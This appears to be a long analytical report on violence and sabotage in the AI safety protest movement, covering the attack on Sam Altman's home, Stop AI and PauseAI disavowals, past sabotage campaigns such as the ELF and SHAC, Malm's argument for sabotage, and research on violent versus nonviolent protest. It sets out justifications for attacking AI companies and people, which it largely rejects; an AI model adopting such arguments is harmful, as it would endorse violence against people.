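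Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI*, condemned the sentence on behalf of a human rights organisation and urged the authorities not to punish peaceful activists disproportionately. But the police had offered Kaufmyn a place to protest, and a chained door can trap people inside. Jenkins's remark about public safety also seems exaggerated, since the building was closed for the weekend and nobody was hurt. A week in jail was light compared with the year Kaufmyn had faced.

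Kaufmyn's conduct fits the usual definition of civil disobedience. She sat openly in front of a door, hurt nobody and said beforehand that she was willing to accept the consequences. She also told reporters that she believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. Someone can therefore hold an extreme version of the belief that critics consider dangerous and still protest nonviolently.

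However, the necessity argument does not itself rule out violence. Reichstadter said he had a right to take "nonviolent direct action to stop an imminent threat to our lives". An arsonist could use the same reasoning by leaving out the word "nonviolent". PauseAI avoids this problem by forbidding all law-breaking, while Stop AI depends on its members to remain nonviolent even when they believe everyone is about to die.

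### Expelling people and warning others

Stop AI applied its rule in November 2025, when Kirchner allegedly renounced nonviolence. The group expelled him, alerted the police and named him publicly. City Journal, which blames the anti-AI movement's ideology for encouraging people like him, credited Stop AI with raising the alarm. It argued that every condition for an assassination was present except a circle of friends willing to ignore the danger.

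Stop AI has been less clear about its other founder, Reichstadter. It says that it removed him, but UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reported that he left in August 2025 amid internal disputes and kept ties with the group. Reichstadter spoke at the group's press conference when Kaufmyn's trial began, and Gazetteer SF described him as currently affiliated with it. The group may have removed him for reasons unrelated to his 2024 remark about shooting AI developers, but letting him speak at its press conference weakens its claim that its leadership is committed to nonviolence in both words and actions.

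Rationalists had tried excluding the Zizians and warning others about them years earlier. CFAR stopped inviting Ziz LaSota, and an anonymous warning about her circle appeared after the 2019 protest at Occidental. In February 2023, after the first attack on Curtis Lind, another warning about the group circulated on LessWrong.

These warnings may have kept some people away from LaSota, but this can't be measured. They did not deter Ophelia Bauckholt and Teresa Youngblut, who both withdrew from their friends after the first warning appeared. Nor could they protect Lind or a border agent, who had no reason to read rationalist websites. Exclusion also gave the circle another grievance against CFAR. An organisation that expels a person loses most of its influence over what that person does next, though this doesn't mean CFAR should have kept inviting someone its staff found alarming.

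Reports to the police carry risks too. The armed response at Occidental, based on a false belief about guns, deepened the circle's hostility. An accurate report distinguishes what the caller saw from what they only fear, and includes whether anyone has seen a weapon.

### Condemnations after April 2026

Several organisations condemned the attack on Altman's home within hours. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment, and wished Altman and his family safety.

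Stop AI also condemned the attack that day and said that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody ever associated with the group was involved, according to Common Dreams (2026). Four days later, it disclosed that Moreno-Gama had joined its public forum. The first statement was hedged, and someone who briefly visits a forum is hardly an associate. But a group that issues a sweeping denial before checking its records invites suspicion when the details come out.

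These events do not seem to have led to stricter screening. PauseAI promised to continue moderating its forums and announced no new checks on people who join. Its safeguarding protocol calls for a review every year and after any significant incident, but the document is undated, so it is unclear whether the attack prompted any revision. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that the company Discord separately banned Moreno-Gama for his conduct outside its platform. Stop AI has begun to direct more of its protests at San Francisco's City Hall instead of AI executives. Kaufmyn's reason was that legislators are the people who need to stop the companies.

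### Are the disavowals sincere?

Critics say that the groups do not mean these condemnations, that they reject violence only because it would hurt their cause, and that their warnings about AI encourage the violence they condemn. Each of these complaints could be true of a group even if the others were not.

The complaint about tactics has some basis in PauseAI's protest code, which gives only one reason for nonviolence, that violence is "the quickest way to undermine our message". PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, published after the attack, calls such acts "morally wrong" and says that the group avoids personal attacks because they are unethical, whether or not they would help its campaign. Giving only the tactical reason in the protest code does not make the moral one insincere, since most people who oppose violence believe both that it is wrong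 and that it would fail.

The complaint about rhetoric is harder for Stop AI to answer. At the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, the AI researcher David Krueger urged people to take nonviolent action, but he also said that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". To a listener who takes that image literally, violence against the companies looks like self-defence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt criticised Elmore more mildly for talking about an urgent timeline towards extinction in a 2024 documentary, but acknowledged that Elmore never advocates violence in it.

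The best evidence that these groups sincerely oppose violence is that they have taken steps an insincere group would avoid. Expelling colleagues or reporting them to the police is much harder than condemning a crime the next day, which even a group that secretly approved would have reason to do. Elmore expelled Stop AI's future founders for wanting to break the law peacefully, long before anyone had attacked an AI executive. Stop AI named its own co-founder as a possible danger shortly before a trial around which it had built much of its publicity.

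Private messages would be even stronger evidence. If leaders joked about violence among themselves, or moderators punished strangers for remarks they tolerated from friends, the groups' public statements would look insincere. Complete moderation logs could show whether moderators did this, and prosecutors or defence lawyers may present some of the private messages in court.

A peaceful record is much weaker evidence than the groups suggest. Suppose a group has 5,000 members, each with a one in a million chance of attacking someone in a given year. The group would have about a 98% chance of going three and a half years without an attack. If its culture made members ten times as likely to attack, the chance would still be about 84%. A group can also keep its record peaceful by defining membership narrowly, as PauseAI's critics accuse it of doing with Moreno-Gama.

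Any large forum about a frightening subject may attract a few people who were already dangerous, so one attack by someone who used a public server does not show that the server made him dangerous. PauseAI is right that no organisation can control everyone who joins, but it can control how its moderators respond. If it published the number of warnings, bans and police reports each year, without names, outsiders could check whether it applies its own rules.

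## What can be learned from sabotage in other movements?

Radical environmentalists, animal rights campaigners and climate activists have argued over whether an urgent cause justifies sabotage. Sabotage and intimidation sometimes closed a site or drove someone out of a field, but most of the industries carried on, and many of the activists went to prison.

### Earth First! and the Earth Liberation Front

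American conservationists founded Earth First! in 1980 because they thought established environmental groups compromised too easily. Members blocked logging roads and sat in trees, and some secretly sabotaged equipment, which they called monkeywrenching. In 1992 activists in Brighton, England, started the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) as a separate name to use for sabotage. It has no members, and anyone who follows its guidelines can claim an attack on its behalf.

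The most destructive American cell called itself the Family. It also used the name of the Animal Liberation Front (ALF), a similar network that began in Britain in the 1970s. LawFuel's *Ten dreveive prison sentences for roles in numerous arsons*, which reproduces a 2007 statement by prosecutors, attributes 20 arsons in five western states to the cell. Its targets included a horse slaughterhouse, timber companies and a car dealership. The costliest fire, at the Vail ski resort in Colorado in 1998, caused $12 million in damage.

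Lewis (2004), an FBI counterterrorism official, told the Senate that the ALF, the ELF and related groups had committed more than 1,100 crimes since 1976 and caused about $110 million in damage. *Pacific Northwest Environmental Extremist and Arsonist Pleads Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, 2022) links one small cell, the Family, to more than 40 crimes and $45 million in damage. If these figures are right, the Family caused about two-fifths of the damage while committing under 4% of the crimes.

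The cell's clearest success was the slaughterhouse in Redmond, Oregon, which never reopened after the 1997 fire. But horse slaughter continued elsewhere in the United States until 2007, when state laws in Texas and Illinois closed the last plants. Vail rebuilt, and in 2000 it opened the expansion that the arsonists had opposed. On one night in May 2001, members burned a poplar farm in Oregon and a research centre at the University of Washington because they objected to genetically engineered trees. But the farm grew conventional hybrids, and the fire at the university also destroyed endangered plants that other researchers were growing.

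The investigation, which the FBI called Operation Backfire, made little progress until a former member agreed to secretly record his friends. In 2007 Judge Ann Aiken sentenced ten people to between 37 and 156 months in prison, a total of almost 72 years. She applied a terrorism enhancement, which lengthens the recommended sentence, to some of them.

Joseph Dibee, who had fled abroad, got a much lighter sentence by waiting. *Environmental arsonist fled the country in 2005 to avoid lengthy prison sentence* (Wilson, 2022) reported that Aiken sentenced him to the two and a half years he had already spent in custody, although prosecutors wanted more than seven. Dibee had at one point argued against the fire, but he had to plead guilty to conspiracy because he knew what the others were planning. He said the arson had "negative consequences, both for me and the environmental movement".

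His case also shows how views of the terrorism label have changed. Lewis (2005) told senators that the ALF, the ELF and the campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences were among the most serious domestic terrorism threats. Senator James Inhofe said it was "only a matter of time" before someone died, according to The Independent's *Eco-militants are greatest terrorist threat, warns FBI*. Nobody appears to have linked the ALF or the ELF to a killing since. The Intercept (2019) reported that the fur and biomedical industries had spent years lobbying for tougher action against activists.

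Supporters told ABC News that the label was a scare tactic, but the Family's members admitted in their guilty pleas that they had tried to influence the government and the public through force and intimidation. Their crimes had a political purpose, even if it was hard to justify ranking the group above movements that had killed people.

### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) came much closer to destroying its target. Three British activists launched the campaign in 1999, after similar campaigns had closed several smaller businesses that bred animals for laboratories. Huntingdon tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other companies, and SHAC aimed to stop anyone from doing business with it.

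Huntingdon could not operate without banks, insurers and suppliers, but a bank or courier might earn very little from Huntingdon and could avoid trouble by dropping the contract. Campaigners therefore put pressure on these companies, and later on the companies that served them. Some campaigners protested lawfully or wrote letters, while others burned cars, threatened people's children and told neighbours that an employee was a paedophile.

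*The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign* (Ellefsen and Busher, 2020) reports that more than 250 companies cut ties with Huntingdon Life Sciences. One activist recalled that about ten people disrupted a company's reception for investors, where someone kicked over a table of champagne. The activist said he read in the Financial Times the next day that the company had abandoned Huntingdon.

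By July 2001 Huntingdon was reportedly hours from bankruptcy. The British government then changed the rules so that the Bank of England could act as its bank, and SHAC never came as close again to bankrupting the company. In 2005 Parliament made it a crime to interfere with contracts in order to harm an animal research organisation. In May 2007, 700 police officers raided 32 addresses in three countries and arrested SHAC's founders. Courts convicted several leaders of conspiracy to blackmail and sentenced one of them, Heather Nicholson, to 11 years in prison.

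SHAC's campaign severely damaged Huntingdon without reducing the animal experiments it opposed. SHAC closed in 2014, blaming government repression, and Huntingdon merged with other companies the following year. British laboratories carried out about 2.7 million procedures on animals in 2000 and 4.1 million in 2013, though much of the rise came from breeding genetically modified mice.

### The attacks on University of California researchers

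Intimidation worked more quickly on individuals. In August 2006 Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), gave up his research on monkeys after repeated protests at his home. "You win," he wrote to activists, and asked them to leave his family alone. Weeks earlier, someone had left a firebomb meant for one of his colleagues at the home of the colleague's elderly neighbour by mistake, but it did not go off.

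Ringach's surrender did not end the attacks. In August 2008 a firebomb forced David Feldheim, a biologist at UC Santa Cruz, to flee his house with his wife and two young children. In March 2009 attackers burned the car of David Jentsch, another UCLA neuroscientist. Jentsch responded by organising a group to defend animal research in public, and hundreds of people marched with it that April. A similar group had formed in 2006 in Oxford, where the university finished a new animal laboratory despite years of protest. Ringach did not return to primate work, but he later defended animal research publicly.

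Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act in November 2006 as a direct response to SHAC's method. An earlier law had covered attacks on laboratories, farms and similar businesses. The new one also protected companies that dealt with them, and covered threats and vandalism that made people fear for their own or their relatives' lives.

Six of SHAC's American organisers had already been convicted under the earlier law and received sentences of one to six years. The case rested largely on a website that publicised attacks and listed targets' home addresses. When prosecutors used the new act against four people over protests at Californian researchers' homes, a judge dismissed the case in 2010 because the indictment did not explain what each had done. No one appears to have been convicted of the bombings.

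### Malm's case for sabotage

Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar and climate activist, made the best-known recent argument for sabotage in his 2021 book *How to Blow Up a Pipeline*.

1. Mass protest has not stopped investment in fossil fuels. In 2018 about two-thirds of the money for new energy projects went to oil, gas and coal.
2. A pipeline or power station usually runs for about 40 years. Limiting global warming therefore requires people to close existing ones early as well as to stop building more.
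3. Governments will not do this unprompted, because they treat private property as untouchable.
4. Sabotage would make investment riskier and show that the equipment can be shut down. Activists could not destroy all of it, so their aim would be to push governments into banning it.
5. Breaking a machine is violence, but it is much less serious than hurting a person because a machine cannot suffer. Destroying what people need to survive, such as their drinking water, is an exception.
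6. Since milder methods have failed and the danger is immense, activists may damage carefully chosen equipment if they take care not to endanger anyone.

Malm wants sabotage to accompany mass protest rather than replace it. He cites the suffragettes and the African National Congress as movements that used both. He thinks the Earth Liberation Front and its allies gained almost nothing because they acted without a mass movement behind them.

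The fourth step is the weakest. In *Is Sabotage a Pipe Dream?* (2022), the political theorist Alyssa Battistoni objects that Malm explains why someone might blow up a pipeline but not how doing so would end the use of fossil fuels. Almost any act looks justified when the alternative is catastrophe, so the moral case is easier to make than the strategic one. She thinks governments are far more likely to shut down movements than pipelines.

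Recent prison sentences support her view. Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya damaged the Dakota Access oil pipeline and its construction equipment in 2016 and 2017 without injuring anyone, and Malm presents them as models. The pipeline still opened in June 2017. A judge later applied the terrorism enhancement and sentenced Reznicek to eight years and Montoya to six.

Battistoni's closest comparison is the Weather Underground, which grew out of the American student movement against the Vietnam War. Its members carried out about 25 bombings, but the war continued for another five years, and she thinks the group divided the left. She expects climate sabotage to split the movement and use up its money on lawyers. She admits her comparisons are as speculative as Malm's and shares his view that existing methods have failed.

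Malm also argues that resistance would be worthwhile even if it were too late to prevent disaster, and compares such resistance to the Warsaw ghetto uprising. Someone who had lost hope of stopping dangerous AI could use the same argument to justify an attack they knew would achieve nothing.

### Just Stop Oil

Just Stop Oil, a British group that demanded an end to new oil and gas licences, relied on disruption instead of secret sabotage. From 2022 its members blocked roads, threw soup at the glass protecting a Van Gogh painting and climbed gantries above the M25, the motorway around London. They usually acted openly and waited for the police. Some also smashed petrol pumps, an act the group considered nonviolent.

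In July 2024 a judge sentenced Roger Hallam, one of the group's founders, to five years in prison for conspiring to disrupt the M25 motorway, and four others to four years each. Much of the evidence came from a video call in which they recruited participants. The judge said the protests had affected more than 700,000 drivers and that one cancer patient had missed an appointment. Hallam's sentence was longer than those of four of the ten arsonists in the Family, though prisoners in England usually serve a smaller share of their sentences than US federal prisoners do. The Court of Appeal reduced Hallam's sentence to four years in 2025.

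Parliament had meanwhile given the police and courts new powers. A 2022 law set a maximum sentence of ten years for causing a public nuisance, and a 2023 law made it a specific offence to lock oneself to objects or to interfere with important infrastructure. Wynd Kaufmyn's 14-day sentence for blocking OpenAI's doors was light by comparison.

Just Stop Oil ended its protests in April 2025 and declared victory, because the Labour government had promised to issue no new oil and gas licences. Labour adopted that policy in 2023, during the protests. But larger environmental groups also wanted it, and Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, condemned Just Stop Oil, so it is unclear how much the group influenced the decision.

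### Did the line between property and people hold?

All these movements said they would not hurt people, but they set different limits. ALF guidelines require "all necessary precautions against harming any animal, human or nonhuman". A member told CBS News that his cell's attacks were nonviolent because nobody was injured, a standard that does not count terrifying a building's owner as violence.

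Saboteurs in these movements mostly kept to their rule against killing. Malm cites a count by the scholar Michael Loadenthal of 27,100 actions by Earth First!, the ALF, the ELF and similar groups between 1973 and 2010. These caused four deaths, all by attackers who belonged to none of the groups, and 99.9% of the actions injured nobody, which leaves about 27 that did. Most of the actions were graffiti or other minor damage, so the overall rate is a poor guide to the danger of arson. The Family's 20 arsons killed nobody, but a record that short is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk of death of up to 14% per fire.

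Precautions have also failed to prevent injuries. Some Earth First! supporters spiked trees, which makes them dangerous to saw, and warned loggers in the hope that nobody would cut them. In 1987 a saw at a Californian mill broke on a spiked log and badly injured a worker, George Alexander. Nobody established who was responsible, and Earth First! activists in the region renounced tree spiking in 1990. Malm acknowledged the risk of accidents when he told the New York Times that he wanted much more sabotage and "can't guarantee that it won't come with accidents", as quoted in The Post Millennial's *Climate activist advocates for sabotage, political violence even if it kills people*.

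The line between damaging property and attacking people was weakest in the animal rights campaigns, which focused on particular people. In February 2001 attackers beat Huntingdon's chief executive, Brian Cass, with a pickaxe handle outside his home. Someone also assaulted the company's marketing director. SHAC's spokeswoman condemned these attacks, but the founder of the ALF did not. In 2004 activists in a separate campaign, against a family that bred guinea pigs for research, stole the remains of a farmer's mother-in-law from her grave. The family eventually stopped breeding the animals.

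Even so, Ellefsen and Busher found that assaults stayed very rare and that nobody in the Huntingdon campaign used lethal force. They write that activists held back because they valued nonviolence, though some defined it narrowly, and because they knew that killing someone would lose them public support. Early successes also made more serious violence seem unnecessary. Some underground activists became more militant when police began arresting people for ordinary protest. The interviews were mostly with open campaigners and did not include direct questions about restraint, so they are weaker evidence of why the secret cells limited their violence.

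### How far the comparison with AI goes

Two writers on AI have drawn very different lessons from these movements, and neither argument depends on sabotage. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued in 2023 that AI safety advocates should copy climate activists' "panic, lobbying, and outrage", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Karpf, in *The Data Center Bankshot*, sees local opposition to data centres as an indirect way to change the rules for the whole AI industry.

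*You can't trust violence* argues that a few acts of environmental sabotage, such as arson and tree spiking, were enough to bring the word "ecoterrorist" into use and make environmentalists in general look more extreme than they were. It therefore advises AI campaigners to count property damage as violence. Much of the public already does, and damage can turn into a fight if an owner uses force to defend the property.

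Researchers who study extremism also make the connection. *Beyond Misuse* places violence over AI in the same tradition as the ELF's arsons and the ALF's attacks on researchers. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* treats both groups as forerunners of anti-technology extremism. That description fits the ALF less well than it fits those in the ELF who wanted to end industrial civilisation, since someone who opposes experiments on monkeys may have no objection to technology.

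A campaign like SHAC's would be harder to carry out against AI companies than against Huntingdon, even though only a few companies build the most advanced systems and they depend on a small number of chip makers and very large data centres. Huntingdon had only about 1,600 employees, and its bankers and insurers lost little by leaving. AI companies are among their suppliers' most valuable customers, and some of those suppliers have invested in them, so it would take far more pressure to make such a supplier leave.

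Governments would also have more reason to intervene. Britain rescued Huntingdon, a fairly small contractor, because it feared for its pharmaceutical industry. In 2024 Britain classed data centres as critical national infrastructure, and the American government treats leadership in AI as a matter of national security. Even if a campaign crippled a leading American company, its American and Chinese competitors could continue.

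Partial success is worth less to someone who fears extinction from AI than it was to the earlier activists. A closed laboratory spares the animals that would have gone there, and a closed power station reduces warming slightly. Yudkowsky has argued that stopping one AI developer would only delay the danger. Malm's argument also depends on equipment that lasts for decades, whereas AI chips become outdated within a few years and companies already expect to replace them. People would also still know how to train a model after a building was destroyed.

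Individual AI researchers might be as easy to frighten as Ringach was. But his field carried on without him, and the attacks led other scientists to organise. An attacker might also drive away someone working on AI safety, since many safety researchers work at the same companies as other AI researchers.

Some saboteurs have already named AI among their reasons. ICCT reported that an attack on power cables in Berlin in early 2026 cut electricity to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The Volcano Group, an anarchist network that had earlier cut the power to a Tesla factory, claimed responsibility and said it wanted to disrupt the fossil fuel industry and AI's energy-intensive data centres. The group attacked only property, but it left residents without electricity in midwinter.

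Police can also learn from past abuses by undercover officers. In Britain, officers who infiltrated environmental groups deceived women into relationships, and some fathered children with them. The Counter Extremism Project advises analysts of threats to data centres to look for a specific target, preparation and the ability to act, and not to treat opposition to AI alone as a sign of danger.

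## Would violence set back the cause of AI safety?

Violence would probably harm the cause of AI safety, because it would not stop other developers and would make campaigners easier to discredit. Research on other movements supports this less firmly than campaigners often claim, and some studies suggest that a movement's radical wing can help its moderates.

### The strategic argument

People made parts of this argument long before anyone attacked Sam Altman's home. Toby Ord warned in 2020 that one person could discredit the whole cause. Members of Stop AI liked to cite research on the success of nonviolent movements, according to *You can't trust violence*.

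After the attack in April 2026, the AI researcher David Krueger said that terrorism would discredit the movement and justify crackdowns on dissent, according to The AI Daily Brief. *You can't trust violence* makes the same predictions and adds that governments would start to treat AI as a national security issue. Officials and companies would then make more decisions in secret, and public oversight and international cooperation would become much harder.

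Attacks might also drive researchers away from safety work, as intimidation drove Dario Ringach out of research on monkeys. But no AI safety researcher is publicly known to have left for this reason.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the fullest case that other developers would carry on. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he applied this argument to companies as well as individual executives. If Google's founders closed all of its AI research, the researchers would join other companies. Ruining one company would not help either, because its competitors would buy the chips it no longer needed.

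Some readers of the essay suggested ways violence might still work. One thought an attacker might hope to frighten developers, who want money and prestige but do not want to die. To stop the technology, an attacker would have to frighten nearly all leading developers, in several countries. Another reader compared violence to a hunger strike, which shows the public that someone thinks the situation is desperate. But hunger strikers risk only their own lives. If an attacker endangers other people, the public may conclude that he or she is dangerous and ignore the warning.

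Yudkowsky also inferred that people who taunt AI's opponents for not being violent expect violence to help their own side. The taunts are weak evidence that it would, since the people posting them may not have thought about strategy at all and could be wrong if they have.

He added that, according to statistics, nonviolent movements achieve their goals more often. A reader asked which statistics he meant.

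### Comparing violent and nonviolent campaigns

The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), in which the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They found that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, but only 26% of the violent ones did. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome, and as violent if it committed a significant amount of violence.

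They gave two main reasons for the difference. More people are willing to join a nonviolent campaign, which puts more pressure on a government. Government violence is also more likely to backfire when its opponents are unarmed, because it turns the public, foreign governments and some of the regime's own supporters against it. Among campaigns that governments met with violence, the nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely to succeed fully as the violent ones. Their theory also predicted that nonviolence would affect whether soldiers and police changed sides, but they found no statistically significant effect.

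Almost all the campaigns in the study sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Stephan and Chenoweth left out major social and economic campaigns, including the American civil rights movement, and took most of their violent cases from lists of civil wars and insurgencies. The writer Ben Case, quoted in Three Acres and Cow's *Who benefits from strong but false claims* (2025), therefore objects that the data compare "armed struggle to civilian struggle" and don't measure riots, vandalism or sabotage. An attack by one person on an executive's home does not fit either category.

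The closest statistical comparison to an attack in the name of AI safety comes from Max Abrahms, whom Stephan and Chenoweth cite. He found that terrorist groups achieved their policy aims only 7% of the time. But terrorist groups are often small and demand a great deal, so many might have failed without violence too.

Another problem is that historians may overlook nonviolent campaigns that failed early, whereas a failed armed uprising usually leaves a record. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged this and asked experts to suggest missing cases. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) describes a later search that found 13 missing campaigns in South America. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth replied that the search may have used different criteria.

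Christoph Dworschak then reran the statistical models from Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, which used the same data. These models are meant to separate the effect of nonviolence from other influences, such as how democratic a country was. In three of the eight models, the effect of nonviolence was not statistically significant. In one of the two most detailed models, which covered 134 campaigns, nonviolence multiplied the odds of success by about 2.6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 7.4. Adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the book's main result. Dworschak concluded that the evidence was inconclusive about whether nonviolence makes success more likely.

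The simple difference between 53% and 26% is much harder to explain by missing cases. For the two rates to be equal, the dataset would have to be missing about 104 failed nonviolent campaigns for every 100 nonviolent campaigns it includes. *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (Anisin 2020) added cases from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell only to 48%. But the simple comparison has another weakness, because people may take up arms mainly where the government is strongest and most brutal, and peaceful campaigns might have failed there as well.

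### Protests and elections in the 1960s

Research on the civil rights era applies more closely to AI campaigners because it concerns public opinion in a democracy. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied protests led by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972. He compared counties within 100 miles of a protest in the two years before a presidential election with similar counties farther away. In counties that were at least 90% white, a nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.6 percentage points. A nearby protest at which protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

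Violent protests might have happened in places that were already turning against the Democrats. To check this, Omar Wasow used the weather in April 1968, when 137 violent protests followed the assassination of Martin Luther King. Rain keeps people at home, so it made unrest less likely in some places for reasons unrelated to politics. He estimated that violent protest reduced the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in overwhelmingly white counties. Rain before the assassination, or later in the month when few protests took place, had no such relationship with the vote. Wasow also simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the violent protests. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who lost to Richard Nixon, won about 75% of the simulations.

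Violence also seems to have changed the subject of public debate. Nonviolent protests drew attention to civil rights, especially when the police or white mobs attacked the protesters. After violent protests, newspapers and members of Congress talked more about riots, and more Americans named crime and disorder as the country's biggest problem. An attack on an AI company could similarly lead to months of discussion about extremists and security instead of the dangers of AI.

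*Do protests work?*, a review of research on protest, rates Wasow's result on violence as medium-quality evidence. It rates his result on nonviolence as low-quality because that analysis did not use the weather or anything similar to establish cause. The reviewer had donated to PauseAI US and admitted to hoping that protests work.

Other studies found that riots sometimes helped the rioters' cause. Wasow cites research finding that violent protest in Los Angeles mobilised voters who supported more liberal education measures, and research linking unrest to higher welfare spending under certain conditions. A study of 119 countries between 1990 and 2019 also found that governments were more likely to make concessions as violent protests became more frequent. A government may give way to repeated riots because restoring order is costly. An isolated attack on an AI executive puts no comparable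 pressure on a government, and even a series of attacks might lead it to arrest more people instead of restricting AI.

### Can a radical wing help moderates?

The strongest evidence against the strategic argument concerns the radical flank effect. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines defines this as the harm or benefit that radical groups cause to the reputation and effectiveness of moderate ones. His earlier research found that donations to moderate civil rights organisations rose during the 1960s as other parts of the movement became more militant. White donors may have given because they preferred the moderates to the militants, but the moderates were also winning major victories, which could also explain the increase.

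Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate one. The second group's description was always the same, but the first group's aims and tactics were each either moderate or radical.

In the first experiment, radical animal rights activists blocked traffic, poured blood on meat delivery trucks and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. In the second, climate activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

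| Average support | First group peaceful | First group radical in tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate animal rights group | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Moderate climate group | 69.3 | 73.2 |

The gain was small, about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments, which used different scales. The moderate group seemed more reasonable by comparison, so people identified with it more. Radical aims made little difference. Support for the radical animal rights group fell much more than support for the moderate group rose, from 3.94 to 2.99. The radical tactics did not reduce support for the wider cause, but the researchers did not report that the tactics increased it. A moderate AI group could therefore become more popular after an attack without persuading anyone to support a pause.

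Simpson and colleagues warned that their design may favour a positive result because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. They also noted that opponents could weaken or reverse the effect by convincing the public that the moderates and radicals belong together. According to PauseAI, some commentators tried this after the attack on Altman's home by calling the suspect a PauseAI activist.

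Research on real climate protests gives mixed results. *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), published by Climate Emergency Fund, which funds climate activism, describes polls taken before and after a wave of Just Stop Oil protests in 2022. Support for the more moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 readers' comments. Articles were more favourable to the moderate group Fridays for Future when coverage of the radical group Last Generation had increased in the previous month. Comments also became more favourable at left-leaning outlets, but less favourable at right-leaning ones. These patterns did not appear over longer periods.

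Other studies have not found that radicals reliably help moderates. Simpson and colleagues cite work by Chenoweth and Kurt Schock that found no general effect in either direction. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues report two experiments. A radical wing increased support for moderates in a British dispute over university catering, but in an American dispute over fracking it only reduced support for the radicals.

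*Does Violent Protest Backfire?*, by Simpson and his colleagues, reports an experiment on how 800 people reacted to clashes between white nationalists and anti-racist protesters. When the anti-racists used violence, support for them fell and support for the white nationalists rose. If violence by their opponents can increase support even for white nationalists, it could probably do the same for AI companies.

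A reader of Yudkowsky's essay reported a weaker result from Orazani and colleagues' 2021 meta-analysis of many experiments. Reading about nonviolent protest increased support for the protesters' cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reading about violent protest had almost no effect on average. This suggests that violence loses the support that peaceful protest would have gained, even if it does not turn people against the cause.

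Much of the evidence that radicals help moderates comes from disruption or damage to property, not from attacks on people.

| Research | What the radical or violent side did | Violence against people? |
|---|---|---|
| Stephan and Chenoweth | Fought armed uprisings | Yes, often on the scale of a war |
| Wasow | Rioted or used violence at protests | Sometimes |
| Simpson and colleagues, 2022 | Blocked roads, damaged property, threw stones at cars | Threatened or risked, but nobody died |
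| Mayrhofer and colleagues | Blocked roads and vandalised property | No |
| Climate Emergency Fund | Disrupted traffic and public events | No |

None of these studies examined an attempt to murder a business leader. The small benefit that moderates gained from stone-throwing might disappear, or turn into a loss, if someone died.

### From toppling governments to stopping a technology

A movement that overthrows a dictator has achieved its main aim, whereas AI campaigners would need restrictions that last for years and apply in every country able to build advanced systems. The 53% success rate is therefore not an estimate of their chances, and peaceful campaigning could fail too. *You can't trust violence* concedes that it is unclear how the research applies to narrower policy aims, but suggests that nonviolence may matter even more for them.

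Some of the reasons nonviolent movements succeed also apply less well to AI. Such movements gain sympathy when governments attack them, but American police have mostly treated AI protesters mildly. Large numbers of people can paralyse a country by refusing to work or pay taxes, but few AI protesters have such power over a company unless they work there or control something it needs.

The idea that opponents may change sides applies better. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that members of a regime are more willing to do so when the opposition does not threaten their lives. Many AI company employees already share the campaigners' fears, as the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* showed. They could refuse dangerous work, report problems or press their employers to accept regulation. Campaigners could lose some of their most useful allies if an attack made these employees afraid of outside critics.

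The civil rights research has limits too. Wasow measured how white voters responded to a struggle over race in which one party was more closely associated with the protesters, whereas worry about AI is common in both American parties. Ryan Enos, one of the researchers who studied the Los Angeles unrest, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the 1960s were a period of nearly peak racial tension and that the riots were far more destructive than recent ones. A single firebomb that injured nobody might have a much smaller effect on voters, or none.

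Campaigners may need political action more than a change in public opinion, since most American adults already think AI is developing too fast. An attack could in theory help by making the issue seem more urgent to politicians. In Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026), Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI rejected the attack, saying "Violence will not help," but hoped the moment would lead people to start listening to the public. However, politicians might respond by protecting AI companies instead of regulating them.

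### What happened after the 2026 attacks

It is still unclear whether the attack on Altman's home changed public opinion, legislation, AI companies' development policies, or donations to and membership of AI safety groups. Its known consequences are mostly statements, tighter security and awkward questions for campaigners.

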